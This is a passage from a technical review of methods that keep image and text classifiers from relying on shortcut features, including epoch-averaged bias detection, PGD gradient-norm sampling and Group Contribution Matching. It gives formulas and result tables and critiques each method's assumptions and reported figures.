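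After each epoch, the algorithm scores every training sample as 1 minus the average of the two probabilities. The final score is the average over all E epochs:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(1-\frac{p^{(e)}_{A,i}+p^{(e)}_{B,i}}{2}\right)$$

A conflicting sample that the networks memorise late in training still has a high average because its score was high in earlier epochs. Samples with a final score of at least 0.8 count as bias-conflicting.

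The threshold η removes the gradient of a low-confidence sample, whereas the factor $p^q$ in GCE only shrinks it. Zhao and colleagues set η to 0.5 for Colored MNIST, 0.1 for Corrupted CIFAR-10, and 0.9 for the two-class datasets. If η is too low, the networks train on conflicting samples and can no longer be used to identify them. If it is too high, the networks never learn the harder aligned samples, which are then mistaken for conflicting ones. An untrained network with ten classes gives each label a probability of about 0.1, so the two networks presumably need some ordinary training on Colored MNIST before any sample can pass the threshold of 0.5.

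The next table shows how much each component contributes. "AP" is average precision. *Recall* is the share of conflicting samples that the method finds, and *precision* is the share of flagged samples that are conflicting. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods' recall at similar precision, which was above 90% on Colored MNIST and just under 80% on CelebA. "Accuracy" is the unbiased accuracy of gradient alignment trained with the resulting groups.

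| Auxiliary model | MNIST AP | MNIST recall | MNIST accuracy | CelebA AP | CelebA recall | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, scored once | 27.0% | 0.8% | 49.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 78.9% |
| Early stopping | 45.6% | 2.2% | 58.9% | 47.9% | 20.6% | 86.2% |
| GCE, scored once | 37.0% | 23.4% | 76.6% | 27.8% | 16.9% | 84.2% |
| Standard training, averaged over epochs | 53.8% | 5.5% | 62.7% | 46.5% | 16.2% | 82.8% |
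| GCE, averaged over epochs | 89.3% | 45.7% | 86.3% | 52.1% | 27.3% | 86.2% |
| One network with threshold, averaged | 95.0% | 67.9% | 88.9% | 61.5% | 39.6% | 87.9% |
| Two networks with threshold, averaged | 98.8% | 84.8% | 89.5% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 89.1% |

Averaging over epochs made the largest difference on Colored MNIST, where it raised the average precision of GCE from 37.0% to 89.3%. The second network added 3.8 points there and 6.1 on CelebA. Going from two networks to four on Colored MNIST added only another 0.2 points.

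### What detection errors cost

Gradient alignment can do worse than standard training when detection is poor. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%, standard training reached 73.6%, but gradient alignment reached only 49.2% when it used groups from a standard network. The detector's recall was 0.8%, so it found about 10 of the 1,200 conflicting images. The rest went into the aligned group, where gradient alignment reduced their weight along with that of every other image. With so few flagged images, about 95% of batches would contain none, and the network would learn nothing from them.

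On Colored MNIST, gradient alignment began to outperform standard training at a recall between 5.5% and 23.4%. On CelebA, where standard training reaches 77.4%, even a recall of 1.5% did not hurt performance. The CelebA networks start from pretrained features, which may make them less dependent on the flagged images, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Beyond a certain point, better detection improves accuracy little. On Colored MNIST, raising recall from 67.9% to 84.8% added 0.6 points of accuracy, and using true bias labels added nothing more by the last epoch. True labels helped more on the more realistic datasets, raising final accuracy by 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 4.4 points on CelebA.

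Detection is also less accurate on those datasets. At the 0.8 cut-off, precision and recall were 77.7% and 65.2% on Waterbirds, and 79.1% and 50.0% on CelebA. On the second Corrupted CIFAR-10 set, both were above 93% at every bias ratio.

False alarms matter more as conflicting samples become scarcer. On the first Corrupted CIFAR-10 set, precision fell from 96.3% at ρ = 95% to 76.0% at ρ = 99.5%, while recall stayed between 92% and 95%. These figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 90 images at the lower ratio and 75 at the higher one. Precision fell because there were 2,500 conflicting images to find at the lower ratio and only 250 at the higher one.

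### Training the biased model on synthetic images

The methods so far all train the auxiliary model on data that contain the conflicting samples, then try to limit how much it memorises them. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) instead trains it only on synthetic images. These come from a *conditional diffusion model*, an image generator trained on the real data to produce pictures of a requested class. If nearly all the landbirds in the training set are on land, nearly all the generated landbirds will be too. The auxiliary model therefore learns the shortcut, but it can't memorise the real exceptions because it never sees them.

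Ciranni and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images per class and used it in two ways. In the first, they ran it on the real training images, treated the ones it misclassified as bias-conflicting (usually only those with an unusually high loss), and passed the estimated groups to group DRO. In the second, they froze the classifier and replaced the biased network in Learning from Failure with it.

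On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.8% with estimated groups and 91.6% with the modified Learning from Failure, about the same as the 91.4% that group DRO reached with true group labels. On BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which gender is a shortcut for age at ρ = 99.5%, accuracy on conflicting test images was 74.7% with estimated groups, compared with 60.1% for standard training and 63.0% for the original Learning from Failure.

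Ciranni and colleagues also report that using the classifier's errors to separate aligned from conflicting training images was 89% accurate on Waterbirds and 96% accurate on BFFHQ. They call these accuracies very high, but labelling every image as aligned would score higher, at 95% and 99.5%. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images are conflicting, so at 89% accuracy, at most 31% of the images flagged as conflicting can be correct. For BFFHQ the limit is about 11%. Group DRO still reached 90.3% on Waterbirds with this unfiltered error set, so the groups were useful despite their low precision.

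The approach takes a lot of computation. Training the generator on the 19,200 BFFHQ images took about 14 hours on one graphics card, even at 64 × 64 pixels. Small datasets may also be a problem because the generated images can be of lower quality.

### Looking for the shortcut inside a trained network

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search for shortcut features instead of bias-conflicting samples. They start with a trained classifier and a separate *audit set* that has class labels but no bias labels. They cut the audit images into patches, record the classifier's activations on them, and break these activations down into a small number of recurring patterns, or *concepts*. On Waterbirds, one concept might respond to birds and another to open water.

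For each misclassified audit image, they then compute how its activations a would have to change to reduce the loss L:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here d is the step size, and the network's weights stay the same. Suppose the network has mistaken a waterbird on land for a landbird. If the step switches on the open-water concept, the network would correct its answer by adding water to the scene. If the network has mistaken a landbird over water for a waterbird, the step should switch the same concept off. The *bias score* of a concept for a given class is

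$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\right)$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of missed members of the class for which the step switches the concept on, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the net share of images wrongly assigned to the class for which it switches the concept off. Unlike 2 − 2p, this score uses the direction of the gradient, so it can say something about which feature caused an error.

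Vitry and colleagues removed every concept with a score above 0.55 from the network's activations at prediction time. Without retraining, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% and 45.4%, respectively. Removing the high-scoring concepts still gave much lower accuracy than Just Train Twice, which retrains the whole network.

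The method did worse on Colored MNIST, where worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.0% when the audit set had the same bias as the training data, and to 15.0% when it was unbiased. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape were too entangled in the activations to remove one without damaging the other. On CelebA, the concepts correlated only weakly with gender, and one of the most common seemed to capture hair length and shape.

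### Blurring the images after training

Kumar flags the training images whose predictions flip under a fixed disturbance, which requires neither a second network nor stopping training at the right time. On Waterbirds, the disturbance is a Gaussian blur that spans about a tenth of the image's width. This method flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

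Overall recall was 70.4%, but precision was only 36.6%, since 293 of the 462 flagged images were bias-aligned. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled the four resulting groups equally often. Given the flagging rates above, about 78% of the sampled images would still be bias-aligned, compared with 95% in the original data and 50% if the true groups were used. Even so, worst-group accuracy came within five percentage points of the 85.8% that Kumar reached by sampling with the true groups.

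Kumar concludes that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to an aligned image does little harm. Zhao and colleagues instead set their cut-off to put precision first. The evidence on Waterbirds favours Kumar, since three detectors with low precision led to large gains. But waterbirds are the rarer class there, and both Just Train Twice and Kumar's sampling give that class more weight, so some of the gain may come from class balance. Zhao and colleagues used data with balanced classes, where aligned images wrongly placed in the conflicting group don't improve class balance and mainly reinforce the shortcut.

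Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and did not vary the amount of blur, so the result is preliminary.

### What each method assumes about the shortcut

| Method | Assumption about the shortcut | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Easier to learn than the intrinsic feature | A suitable value of q |
| Liu and colleagues | Learned well before the network fits the exceptions | Validation images with group labels |
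| Zhao and colleagues | Easier to learn than the intrinsic feature | A confidence threshold that suits the task |
| Ciranni and colleagues | Present in at least about 95% of each class and reproducible by an image generator | Enough images to train the generator |
| Vitry and colleagues | Visible in small patches and separable from other features inside the network | An audit set with enough misclassified images |
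| Kumar | Still recognisable after blurring | A fully trained network that has memorised its exceptions |

The last assumption may not hold for every shortcut. Kumar chose a blur that destroys fine detail but preserves colour and coarse structure, which suits backgrounds of water or forest. The shortcuts in the second Corrupted CIFAR-10 set are kinds of noise and blur, so blurring those images could remove the shortcut and flip the predictions on aligned images too. Vitry and colleagues face a similar problem with gender in CelebA, because its cues are spread across the face and no single patch contains them all.

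The methods that sort samples by the biased model's errors also assume that a sample is difficult because it conflicts with the shortcut, but mislabelled or unusual images can cause the same errors. Most of these methods have settings that are hard to choose without knowing the bias. Zhao and colleagues report good detection for a range of thresholds around the one they chose for Colored MNIST, but they used 0.5 for that dataset and 0.1 for Corrupted CIFAR-10, although both have ten classes. They attribute the choice to the number of classes and the difficulty of the task, which a user without bias labels could not check directly.

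## Can gradient size decide how often each sample is drawn?

Ahn and colleagues proposed Per-sample Gradient-norm based Debiasing (PGD), which draws each training sample with probability proportional to the size of its gradient on a biased network. PGD doesn't sort samples into aligned and conflicting groups, so it needs no cut-off between them. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, it reached 96.9% unbiased accuracy, compared with 60.9% for standard training. Results on other datasets are mixed, and the theory behind the method covers a much simpler case than the experiments.

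### The three steps

The first step is to train a biased network on uniformly drawn mini-batches. The loss is generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7, which discourages the network from fitting the conflicting samples.

The second step is to freeze this network and compute, for every training sample, the gradient $g_i$ of the ordinary cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The probability of drawing sample i is then

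$$\pi_i = \frac{\|g_i\|_2}{\sum_j \|g_j\|_2}$$

In the third step, the same network continues training with ordinary cross-entropy on mini-batches drawn with these probabilities. In most of the experiments, random crops, rotations and colour changes make an image look different each time it is drawn.

The last-layer norm is again the size of the logit gradient times the size of the features, which Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, write for the L2 norm as

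$$\|g_i\|_2 = \|p(\cdot|x_i) - \text{onehot}(y_i)\|_2 \cdot \|h_i\|_2$$

where $h_i$ is the list of features that enters the last layer. (If the layer's bias terms count too, the second factor becomes $\sqrt{\|h_i\|_2^2+1}$.) Of two images with the same error, the one with features twice as long comes up twice as often.

Suppose a training set has 990 aligned images with a gradient norm of 0.05 each and 10 conflicting ones with a gradient norm of 1.5 each. The norms add up to 49.5 for the aligned images and 15 for the conflicting ones, so sampling in proportion to the norm gives the conflicting images 15/64.5, or about 23%, of the draws instead of 1%. In 1,000 draws, each conflicting image comes up about 23 times on average and each aligned one about 0.8 times.

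Just Train Twice also repeats difficult samples, but its user has to choose how often. When Ahn and colleagues ran it for comparison, they set the number of repeats to one over the share of conflicting samples, which someone who doesn't know the bias could not do. In PGD the biased network determines the ratio. If conflicting samples have norms k times as large as aligned ones, their share of the draws is

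$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,k}{(1-\rho)\,k + \rho}$$

which is 23% for k = 30 and 50% for k = 99 when ρ = 99%. The user still has to choose q and the length of the first training run, and both affect k.

PGD computes the probabilities once and keeps them fixed. Ahn and colleagues also tried updating them after every epoch, but accuracy at ρ = 99.5% fell from 96.9% to 92.2%, which they attribute to the changing training distribution. At ρ = 99% the two versions were within 0.2 points of each other, so the extra computation gained nothing in either case. A single computation of the norms took less than 90 seconds, and nearly all of PGD's extra computing time comes from training for about twice as long as usual.

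Fixed probabilities should in principle share the weakness of static reweighting, since a conflicting image keeps its high probability after the network has memorised it. PGD also starts its second round from a network that already relies on the shortcut. In the earlier experiment with gradient alignment, a network that spent its first 100 epochs on aligned images never caught up. PGD still did very well on Colored MNIST. One possible reason is that gradient alignment corrects an already biased network only weakly, while PGD keeps sampling the conflicting images at a high rate. The network architectures also differ, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

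### From worst-case loss to Fisher information

Ahn and colleagues justify sampling by gradient norm in several stages. They begin with a *min-max* problem, which asks for the drawing probabilities that give the lowest test loss on the worst possible distribution of test inputs:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[-\log p(y|x;\hat\theta_\pi)\right]$$

Here q is any distribution of correctly labelled test inputs, and $\hat\theta_\pi$ denotes the parameters that minimise the training loss when sample i has weight $\pi_i$. Group DRO solves a similar problem over a fixed list of groups, but this version has no groups.

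They then bound the test loss using *Fisher information*, a matrix that measures how precisely data can pin down a model's parameters. For inputs from a distribution P, it is

$$I_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(y|x;\theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y|x;\theta)^\top\right]$$

where the labels come from the model itself. In classical statistics, parameters estimated from n samples scatter around the true ones with a covariance of about $I_P^{-1}/n$. The *trace* of the inverse matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is therefore n times the total variance of the estimates.

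A second-order approximation of the test loss around the true parameters θ* turns this scatter into an expected loss of about $\frac{1}{2n}\mathrm{Tr}[I_p^{-1}I_q]$, where p is the distribution of training inputs. For positive definite matrices, the trace of a product is at most the product of the traces. This separates the training data from the test data:

$$\text{expected test loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[I_p(\hat\theta)^{-1}\right]\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[I_q(\theta^*)\right]$$

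Nobody can control the second trace, because it depends on the test distribution. Ahn and colleagues therefore aim to reduce the first. They replace the Fisher information with an empirical version that uses the actual training labels and the drawing probabilities, and arrive at the objective

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{Tr}\left[\hat I_\pi(\hat\theta_\pi)^{-1}\right], \qquad \hat I_\pi(\theta) = \sum_i \pi_i\, g_i g_i^\top$$

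In this formula, $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to all the parameters, evaluated at θ.

### The case with one parameter

This objective is too hard to solve for a real network, so Ahn and colleagues solve it for a model with a single parameter θ and two sets of samples. Every sample in the majority set M has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta+a)^2$, which is lowest at θ = −a, and every sample in the minority set m has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-a)^2$, which is lowest at θ = a.

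Let w be the share of draws that goes to the majority. Training stops where the weighted gradients cancel:

$$w(\theta+a) + (1-w)(\theta-a) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = a(1-2w)$$

At that point a majority sample has gradient $2a(1-w)$ and a minority sample has gradient $-2aw$. The empirical Fisher information is now a single number:

$$\hat I = w\cdot 4a^2(1-w)^2 + (1-w)\cdot 4a^2w^2 = 4a^2\,w(1-w)$$

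Its inverse is smallest when w = 1/2, so the best sampling takes half its draws from each set. θ then settles at 0, midway between the two targets.

After uniform training, sampling by gradient norm splits the next round's draws equally between the majority and minority sets. With 990 majority samples and 10 minority ones, uniform sampling gives the majority a weight of w = 0.99, and training ends at θ = −0.98a. Each majority sample then has a gradient of size 0.02a, and each minority sample has one of size 1.98a. The gradient sizes in each set add up to 19.8a, so each set gets half the draws. These totals must be equal because uniform training stops when the two sets' total gradients cancel.

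The same thing happens in an idealised two-class network that uses only the shortcut. Its best confidence is ρ, the share of aligned samples, so the logit gradient norm is √2(1 − ρ) for an aligned sample and √2ρ for a conflicting one. Since conflicting samples make up the remaining 1 − ρ of the data, the two groups have the same total gradient norm. If all samples have equally long features, sampling in proportion to last-layer gradient norm gives each group exactly half the draws.

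### What remains unproved for deep networks

The one-parameter model has nothing that corresponds to an intrinsic feature. Its two sets have opposite optimal values of θ, so the best it can do is compromise. A digit classifier can classify both kinds of image correctly by learning shape, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that equal sampling will make it do so rather than memorise the conflicting images.

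The balance between the sets also depends on all samples in a set having the same gradient, which means gradients within a set cannot cancel each other. If the network fits every training image perfectly, all the gradients approach zero and the inverse of the empirical Fisher information grows without limit, so the inverse predicts that network's test loss poorly.

PGD departs from the theorem by training its biased network with generalised cross-entropy. In the idealised two-class network at ρ = 99%, setting q = 0.7 would bring confidence on aligned samples so close to 1 that conflicting samples would receive more than 99.99% of the draws. Real networks don't reach this limit, but Do and colleagues point out that aligned samples may contribute almost nothing to the second round, and suggest that this explains some of PGD's weaker results.

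The bound is proved only for parameters found by uniform sampling. It also rests on classical assumptions, which include that different parameter values always give different models. Neural networks violate this assumption, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing any prediction.

Two of the assumptions contradict each other. The first is that the ideal model gives every true label a probability of exactly 1. The gradient of log p is then zero for every label this model can produce, so the model's Fisher information is also zero. The second is that the Fisher information is always invertible, but a zero matrix has no inverse. Ahn and colleagues introduced the first assumption when they adapted the proof from earlier work, so a weaker version might repair the argument. As it stands, the bound is best read as motivation for the method.

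In real networks trained on Colored MNIST and a harder dataset, Multi-bias MNIST, PGD lowered the objective, the trace of the inverse, compared with uniform sampling, as intended. These measurements don't establish whether the lower trace caused the higher accuracy.

### Results on images

For Colored MNIST, Ahn and colleagues coloured 55,000 training digits and tested on 10,000 images in which colour and digit were independent. Each Multi-bias MNIST image contains a digit, a letter, an item of clothing and a Japanese character, each with its own colour. The task is to name the digit, and each of the other seven attributes is a shortcut that matches it with probability ρ. At ρ = 90%, all seven shortcuts match the digit in about 48% of the images, and in most of the others only one or two conflict with it.

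The table gives unbiased accuracies, averaged over three runs. Within each dataset, all methods used the same data augmentation. "Feature swapping", a method by Lee and colleagues, trains on features recombined from different images.

| Dataset | ρ | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Feature swapping | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 60.9% | 91.4% | 85.8% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
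| Colored MNIST | 95% | 95.1% | 98.2% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Multi-bias MNIST | 90% | 25.2% | 19.2% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 61.4% |
| Multi-bias MNIST | 80% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 68.0% | 61.6% | 89.1% |
| Multi-bias MNIST | 70% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 23.1% | 28.8% | 25.3% | 30.0% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 33.6% | 36.4% | 42.0% |

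The most impressive result is on Multi-bias MNIST. With seven shortcuts, splitting the images into aligned and conflicting groups discards most of the information, and graded probabilities may suit such data better. Just Train Twice was at a disadvantage throughout, because Ahn and colleagues tuned it on biased data rather than on the labelled validation set that its designers used.

On Colored MNIST, PGD's lead over feature swapping is small but appears to be real when the bias is strong. A t-test over 25 runs of each method gave p-values of 0.016 at ρ = 99.5% and 0.012 at 99%, but 0.29 at 95%. At ρ = 99%, the paper reports two different accuracies for PGD (98.35% and 97.35%), both above the 96.9% of its closest rivals.

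PGD does little harm when there is no shortcut to remove. It scored 98.4% against 99.0% for standard training when colours were assigned independently of the digits, and 94.8% against 94.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10.

### CelebA and CivilComments

On the original CelebA data, PGD's worst-group accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 47.7% for standard training and 81.5% for Just Train Twice. PGD's reported average accuracy is 88.6%, which can't be right if both figures come from the same runs, because an average can't be lower than the worst group. The results of a second experiment with a smaller network, ResNet-18, don't have this inconsistency. PGD reached 82.7% on the worst group and 89.3% on average, while standard training reached 41.0% and 80.5%. The best competing method was only 0.2 points behind PGD on the worst group.

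On CivilComments, Ahn and colleagues' method, PGD, raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.6% to 70.6% without lowering average accuracy. Just Train Twice reached 69.3%. Like Just Train Twice, PGD may be correcting class imbalance here as much as the shortcut, because toxic comments are the rarer class and probably have larger gradients on the biased model.

### The biased loss, augmentation and the choice of norm

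Sampling by gradient norm is only one part of PGD. Ahn and colleagues removed generalised cross-entropy and data augmentation separately and together:

| Loss for the biased network | Augmentation | Colored MNIST, ρ = 99.5% | Multi-bias MNIST, ρ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | 84.9% | 40.6% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | No | 93.2% | 45.7% |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 91.2% | 46.7% |
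| Generalised cross-entropy | Yes | 96.9% | 61.4% |

Even without the biased loss or augmentation, the method does better on Multi-bias MNIST than any competing method did with augmentation. On Colored MNIST, it falls behind Learning from Failure without these additions, so its lead there depends on them. On Multi-bias MNIST, the biased loss alone adds 5 points and augmentation alone adds 6, but together they add 21. A plausible reason is that a more biased network causes a few conflicting images to be drawn more often, so variation among those images matters more.

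The strength of the biased loss matters most when conflicting images are scarce. At ρ = 99.5%, final accuracy was 89.9% with q = 0.3, 94.7% with 0.5, 96.9% with 0.7 and 96.8% with 0.9. At ρ = 95%, accuracy was between 98.6% and 98.8% for all four values of q.

The choice of norm made less difference, although the squared L2 norm worked least well. Ahn and colleagues also replaced the loss in Learning from Failure with the gradient norm, which raised the method's accuracy at ρ = 99.5% from 91.4% to 93.3%.

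That is a modest gain compared with the collapse to 30.6% when they used the loss for PGD's own sampling. An observation by Do and colleagues may help explain the collapse. During training with generalised cross-entropy, the average loss on conflicting samples rose even as the network classified more of them correctly, because it gave ever lower probabilities to the correct labels of those it still got wrong. The loss has no upper limit, so sampling by loss may draw a few extreme images too often.

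### Drawing samples more often or weighting them more

Drawing a sample more often and multiplying its loss by a weight have the same average effect on the gradient, but they can train a network differently. Ahn and colleagues tried both with the same gradient norms. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, sampling reached 96.9% and weighting 94.7%. At ρ = 99% and 95%, the differences were below 0.2 points. They cite an argument that sampling is more stable.

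Do and colleagues found the opposite on harder images. They compared weighting and sampling using true bias labels, which rules out detection errors, with weights based on how common each label is among images with the same shortcut value. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 99.5%, weighting reached 36.5% and sampling 31.0%. On a class-balanced version of CelebA at the same ratio, weighting reached 86.5% and sampling 78.5%. They found no difference on Colored MNIST.

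On Corrupted CIFAR-10, sampling did well early and then declined. Do and colleagues suspect that the batches lacked variety, because a few conflicting images filled many places in each batch while many aligned images hardly appeared. They used only random crops and flips on this dataset, and only flips on CelebA. Ahn and colleagues used much stronger augmentation on Colored MNIST, which may explain why sampling held up better there.

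Results from Do and colleagues also provide some support for the even split in the one-parameter theorem. Their own method, *loss weighting*, gives each sample a weight of $1/p_B(y|x)$, capped at a value the user sets, where $p_B$ is the biased network's probability for the true label. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, accuracy on conflicting images peaked with a cap of 200. If aligned images have a weight close to 1, a weight of 200 gives the 0.5% of conflicting images about half the total weight, well short of the 90% needed to remove the correlation completely.

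### A re-test without colour changes

Random colour changes can weaken a colour shortcut on their own, so Do and colleagues left them out when they re-tested PGD with the same networks and optimisers as the other methods. The table gives test accuracies.

| Dataset | ρ | Standard training | Learning from Failure | PGD | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 80.2% | 93.4% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
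| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 28.0% | 42.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 34.6% | 53.4% | 47.4% | 51.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 63.6% | 70.5% |
| CelebA, balanced classes | 99.5% | 77.4% | 77.8% | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA, balanced classes | 99% | 80.6% | 85.5% | 79.3% | 86.4% |
| CelebA, balanced classes | 95% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 83.5% | 87.4% |

PGD's accuracy on Colored MNIST hardly changed, so its success there does not depend on colour augmentation. Its gain over standard training fell from 36 points in the original experiment to 16, because standard training did much better. The two teams used similar small convolutional networks, but Do and colleagues coloured the background instead of the digit and used no augmentation on this dataset.

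On CelebA, PGD matched standard training at ρ = 99.5% and did worse at the other two ratios. It gained 41 points on the original CelebA, but that figure is for worst-group accuracy, while the first comparison used test accuracy. The original data also have far fewer blond than non-blond people, so some of PGD's gain there may come from drawing the rarer class more often. Do and colleagues tuned their own method but mostly kept the default settings of competing methods, so PGD might have done better with tuning.

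The length of the first training run could matter a great deal. In the re-test, PGD did best on Colored MNIST when the biased network trained for a single epoch, but on Corrupted CIFAR-10 it needed a large number of epochs, in some cases hundreds, to do its best. Colour is so easy to learn that one epoch is enough, and with more training the network starts to recognise digits too. At ρ = 95%, Do and colleagues' biased network reached about 90% test accuracy on Colored MNIST after ten epochs, and by then its gradients were little help in identifying the images that conflict with the shortcut. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 99% and 99.5%, the biased network was still poor at recognising objects after 160 epochs. Someone who does not know what the shortcut is would have no obvious way to tell which case applies.

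## What changes when the gradients of whole groups are matched or combined?

Gradient alignment and PGD both reduce each sample's gradient to its length, which discards its direction. Two other methods first average the gradients of a whole group as vectors, so opposing gradients within the group cancel. *Group Contribution Matching* penalises differences in size between the gradients of two groups. *GERNE* computes gradients on two batches, one with a weaker shortcut than the other, and extrapolates from them.

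### The contribution of a group

Group Contribution Matching comes from research on fairness, where a protected attribute such as gender plays the part of the shortcut. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness via Group Contribution Matching*, define a group's contribution as the amount by which training on it lowers the loss on test data. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the summed parameter gradients of two groups in a batch, and u the gradient of the test loss. A training step moves the parameters by $-\eta(v_0+v_1)$, so for a small step the test loss falls by about

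$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta\, u\cdot v_0 + \eta\, u\cdot v_1$$

Each term is one group's contribution to that step, and summing a group's terms over all steps gives its contribution to the whole run. The contribution depends on the gradient's direction as well as its length. If u is (1, 0), a group with gradient (0.5, 0) contributes 0.5η, while a group with the longer gradient (0, 3) contributes nothing because its gradient is perpendicular to u.

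Computing u at every step would be expensive. Li and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the training and test data have the same distribution, which makes u roughly proportional to $v_0+v_1$. They then consider one parameter w at a time. The groups contribute equally to it when

$$(v_{0,w}+v_{1,w})\,v_{0,w} = (v_{0,w}+v_{1,w})\,v_{1,w}, \quad \text{so} \quad v_{0,w}^2 = v_{1,w}^2$$

The two entries must therefore have the same size, but they can have opposite signs. The *group contribution disparity* score averages the ratio of these sizes over all p parameters, separately for each label y:

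$$r_y = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{w}\frac{n_{0y}\,|g_{0y,w}|}{n_{1y}\,|g_{1y,w}|}$$

Here n is the number of the group's samples in the batch, and g is their average gradient. A score of 1 is supposed to indicate equal contributions.

The assumption about the test data fails in the situation that makes shortcuts harmful. Suppose a two-class network uses only colour, and one label has 90 aligned samples and 10 conflicting ones. At the confidence that minimises training loss, each aligned sample has a gradient of 0.1 on the colour weight and each conflicting one has a gradient of −0.9. The sums are 9 and −9, so the score for that weight is 1. If the test data has the same mix, the test gradient is zero and neither group affects the test loss. If the test data has equal numbers of both, the average gradient is −0.4, so the aligned samples raise the test loss by 3.6η and the conflicting ones lower it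 by the same amount, but the score is still 1.

Averaging the ratios also makes scores above 1 hard to interpret. If group 0's gradient is twice as large as group 1's on half of the parameters and half as large on the rest, the score is 1.25, and it is still 1.25 when the groups are swapped.

### Equal counts, unequal contributions

Oversampling repeats samples from the smaller groups until every group is the same size, which on average gives every group's loss the same weight. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), a paper on a clinical heart-failure algorithm, cites several earlier findings that variants of oversampling perform about as well as group DRO on worst-group accuracy. But equal loss weights do not produce equal gradients when the network fits some groups better than others.

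Li and colleagues tracked the disparity score with and without oversampling on two datasets. On CelebA, they trained a ResNet-18 to predict whether a face was labelled attractive. In standard training, an average batch had 51 attractive faces of one gender and 16 of the other, and the score for the attractive label was 3.0. With oversampling, each batch had 32 faces from every group, and the score fell to about 1.5 for both labels. The *equalised odds gap*, which is the difference in true positive rates between the genders plus the difference in false positive rates, fell from 0.480 to 0.049. Oversampling removed most of the unfairness here, although the score stayed above 1.

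The faces labelled unattractive show the same thing without oversampling. The score was 1.76 even though standard batches contained 34 of one gender and 35 of the other. Some of the excess over 1 may come from averaging ratios, since noise in the two gradients alone can push the average above 1.

On Adult, a table of personal data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, oversampling widened the equalised odds gap from 0.096 to 0.140. An average batch in standard training contained 10 high-earning women and 57 high-earning men, while oversampling drew 100 samples from every group. This reduced the disparity score for low earners but increased it for high earners.

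Li and colleagues conclude that unequal contributions cause the unfairness. The Adult result shows that equal counts are not always enough, but the evidence for the causal claim is weaker. It is a correlation between the score and the gap across a handful of training runs, and a network that treats two groups differently will usually have different gradients on them whatever the cause.

### Matching sizes but not directions

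Their remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \sum_{w}\sum_{y}\big(|g_{0y,w}| - |g_{1y,w}|\big)$$

This is the formula as printed, and it can't be quite right. Without an absolute value or a square around the difference, the penalty is not lowest when the sizes match. It keeps falling as group 0's gradients shrink and group 1's grow. The stated aim of matching the two sizes requires

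$$\sum_{w}\sum_{y}\Big||g_{0y,w}| - |g_{1y,w}|\Big|$$

or something similar. The paper links to no code, so it is uncertain which version produced the results.

The penalty compares average gradients, while the disparity score compares sums. The two comparisons are equivalent only when the groups have the same number of samples. In the paper's tests of alternative penalties, the results at λ = 0 are the same as those for oversampling, which suggests that Li and colleagues apply the penalty to oversampled batches.

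A second version multiplies each group's term by $c^T$, where c is the average probability the network gives to the correct label in that group and T is 0 or 2. Assuming the outer absolute value, the penalty with T = 2 is zero when the less confident group has a larger gradient by a certain ratio. For example, if the groups' confidences are 0.6 and 0.8, the gradient for the group at 0.6 must be 1.78 times as large as the other. This ratio plays a role similar to that of γ in gradient alignment, except that it changes as the network learns.

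Li and colleagues call this version gradient reweighing, but it works differently from multiplying a group's loss by a weight. Gradient alignment rescales the gradients at the network's current parameters, whereas the penalty moves the parameters toward values where the two gradients have the same size. Finding that direction requires a *second-order derivative* (the derivative of a gradient). Memorisation also satisfies the penalty, because if the network fits every training sample perfectly, all the gradients are zero and therefore match.

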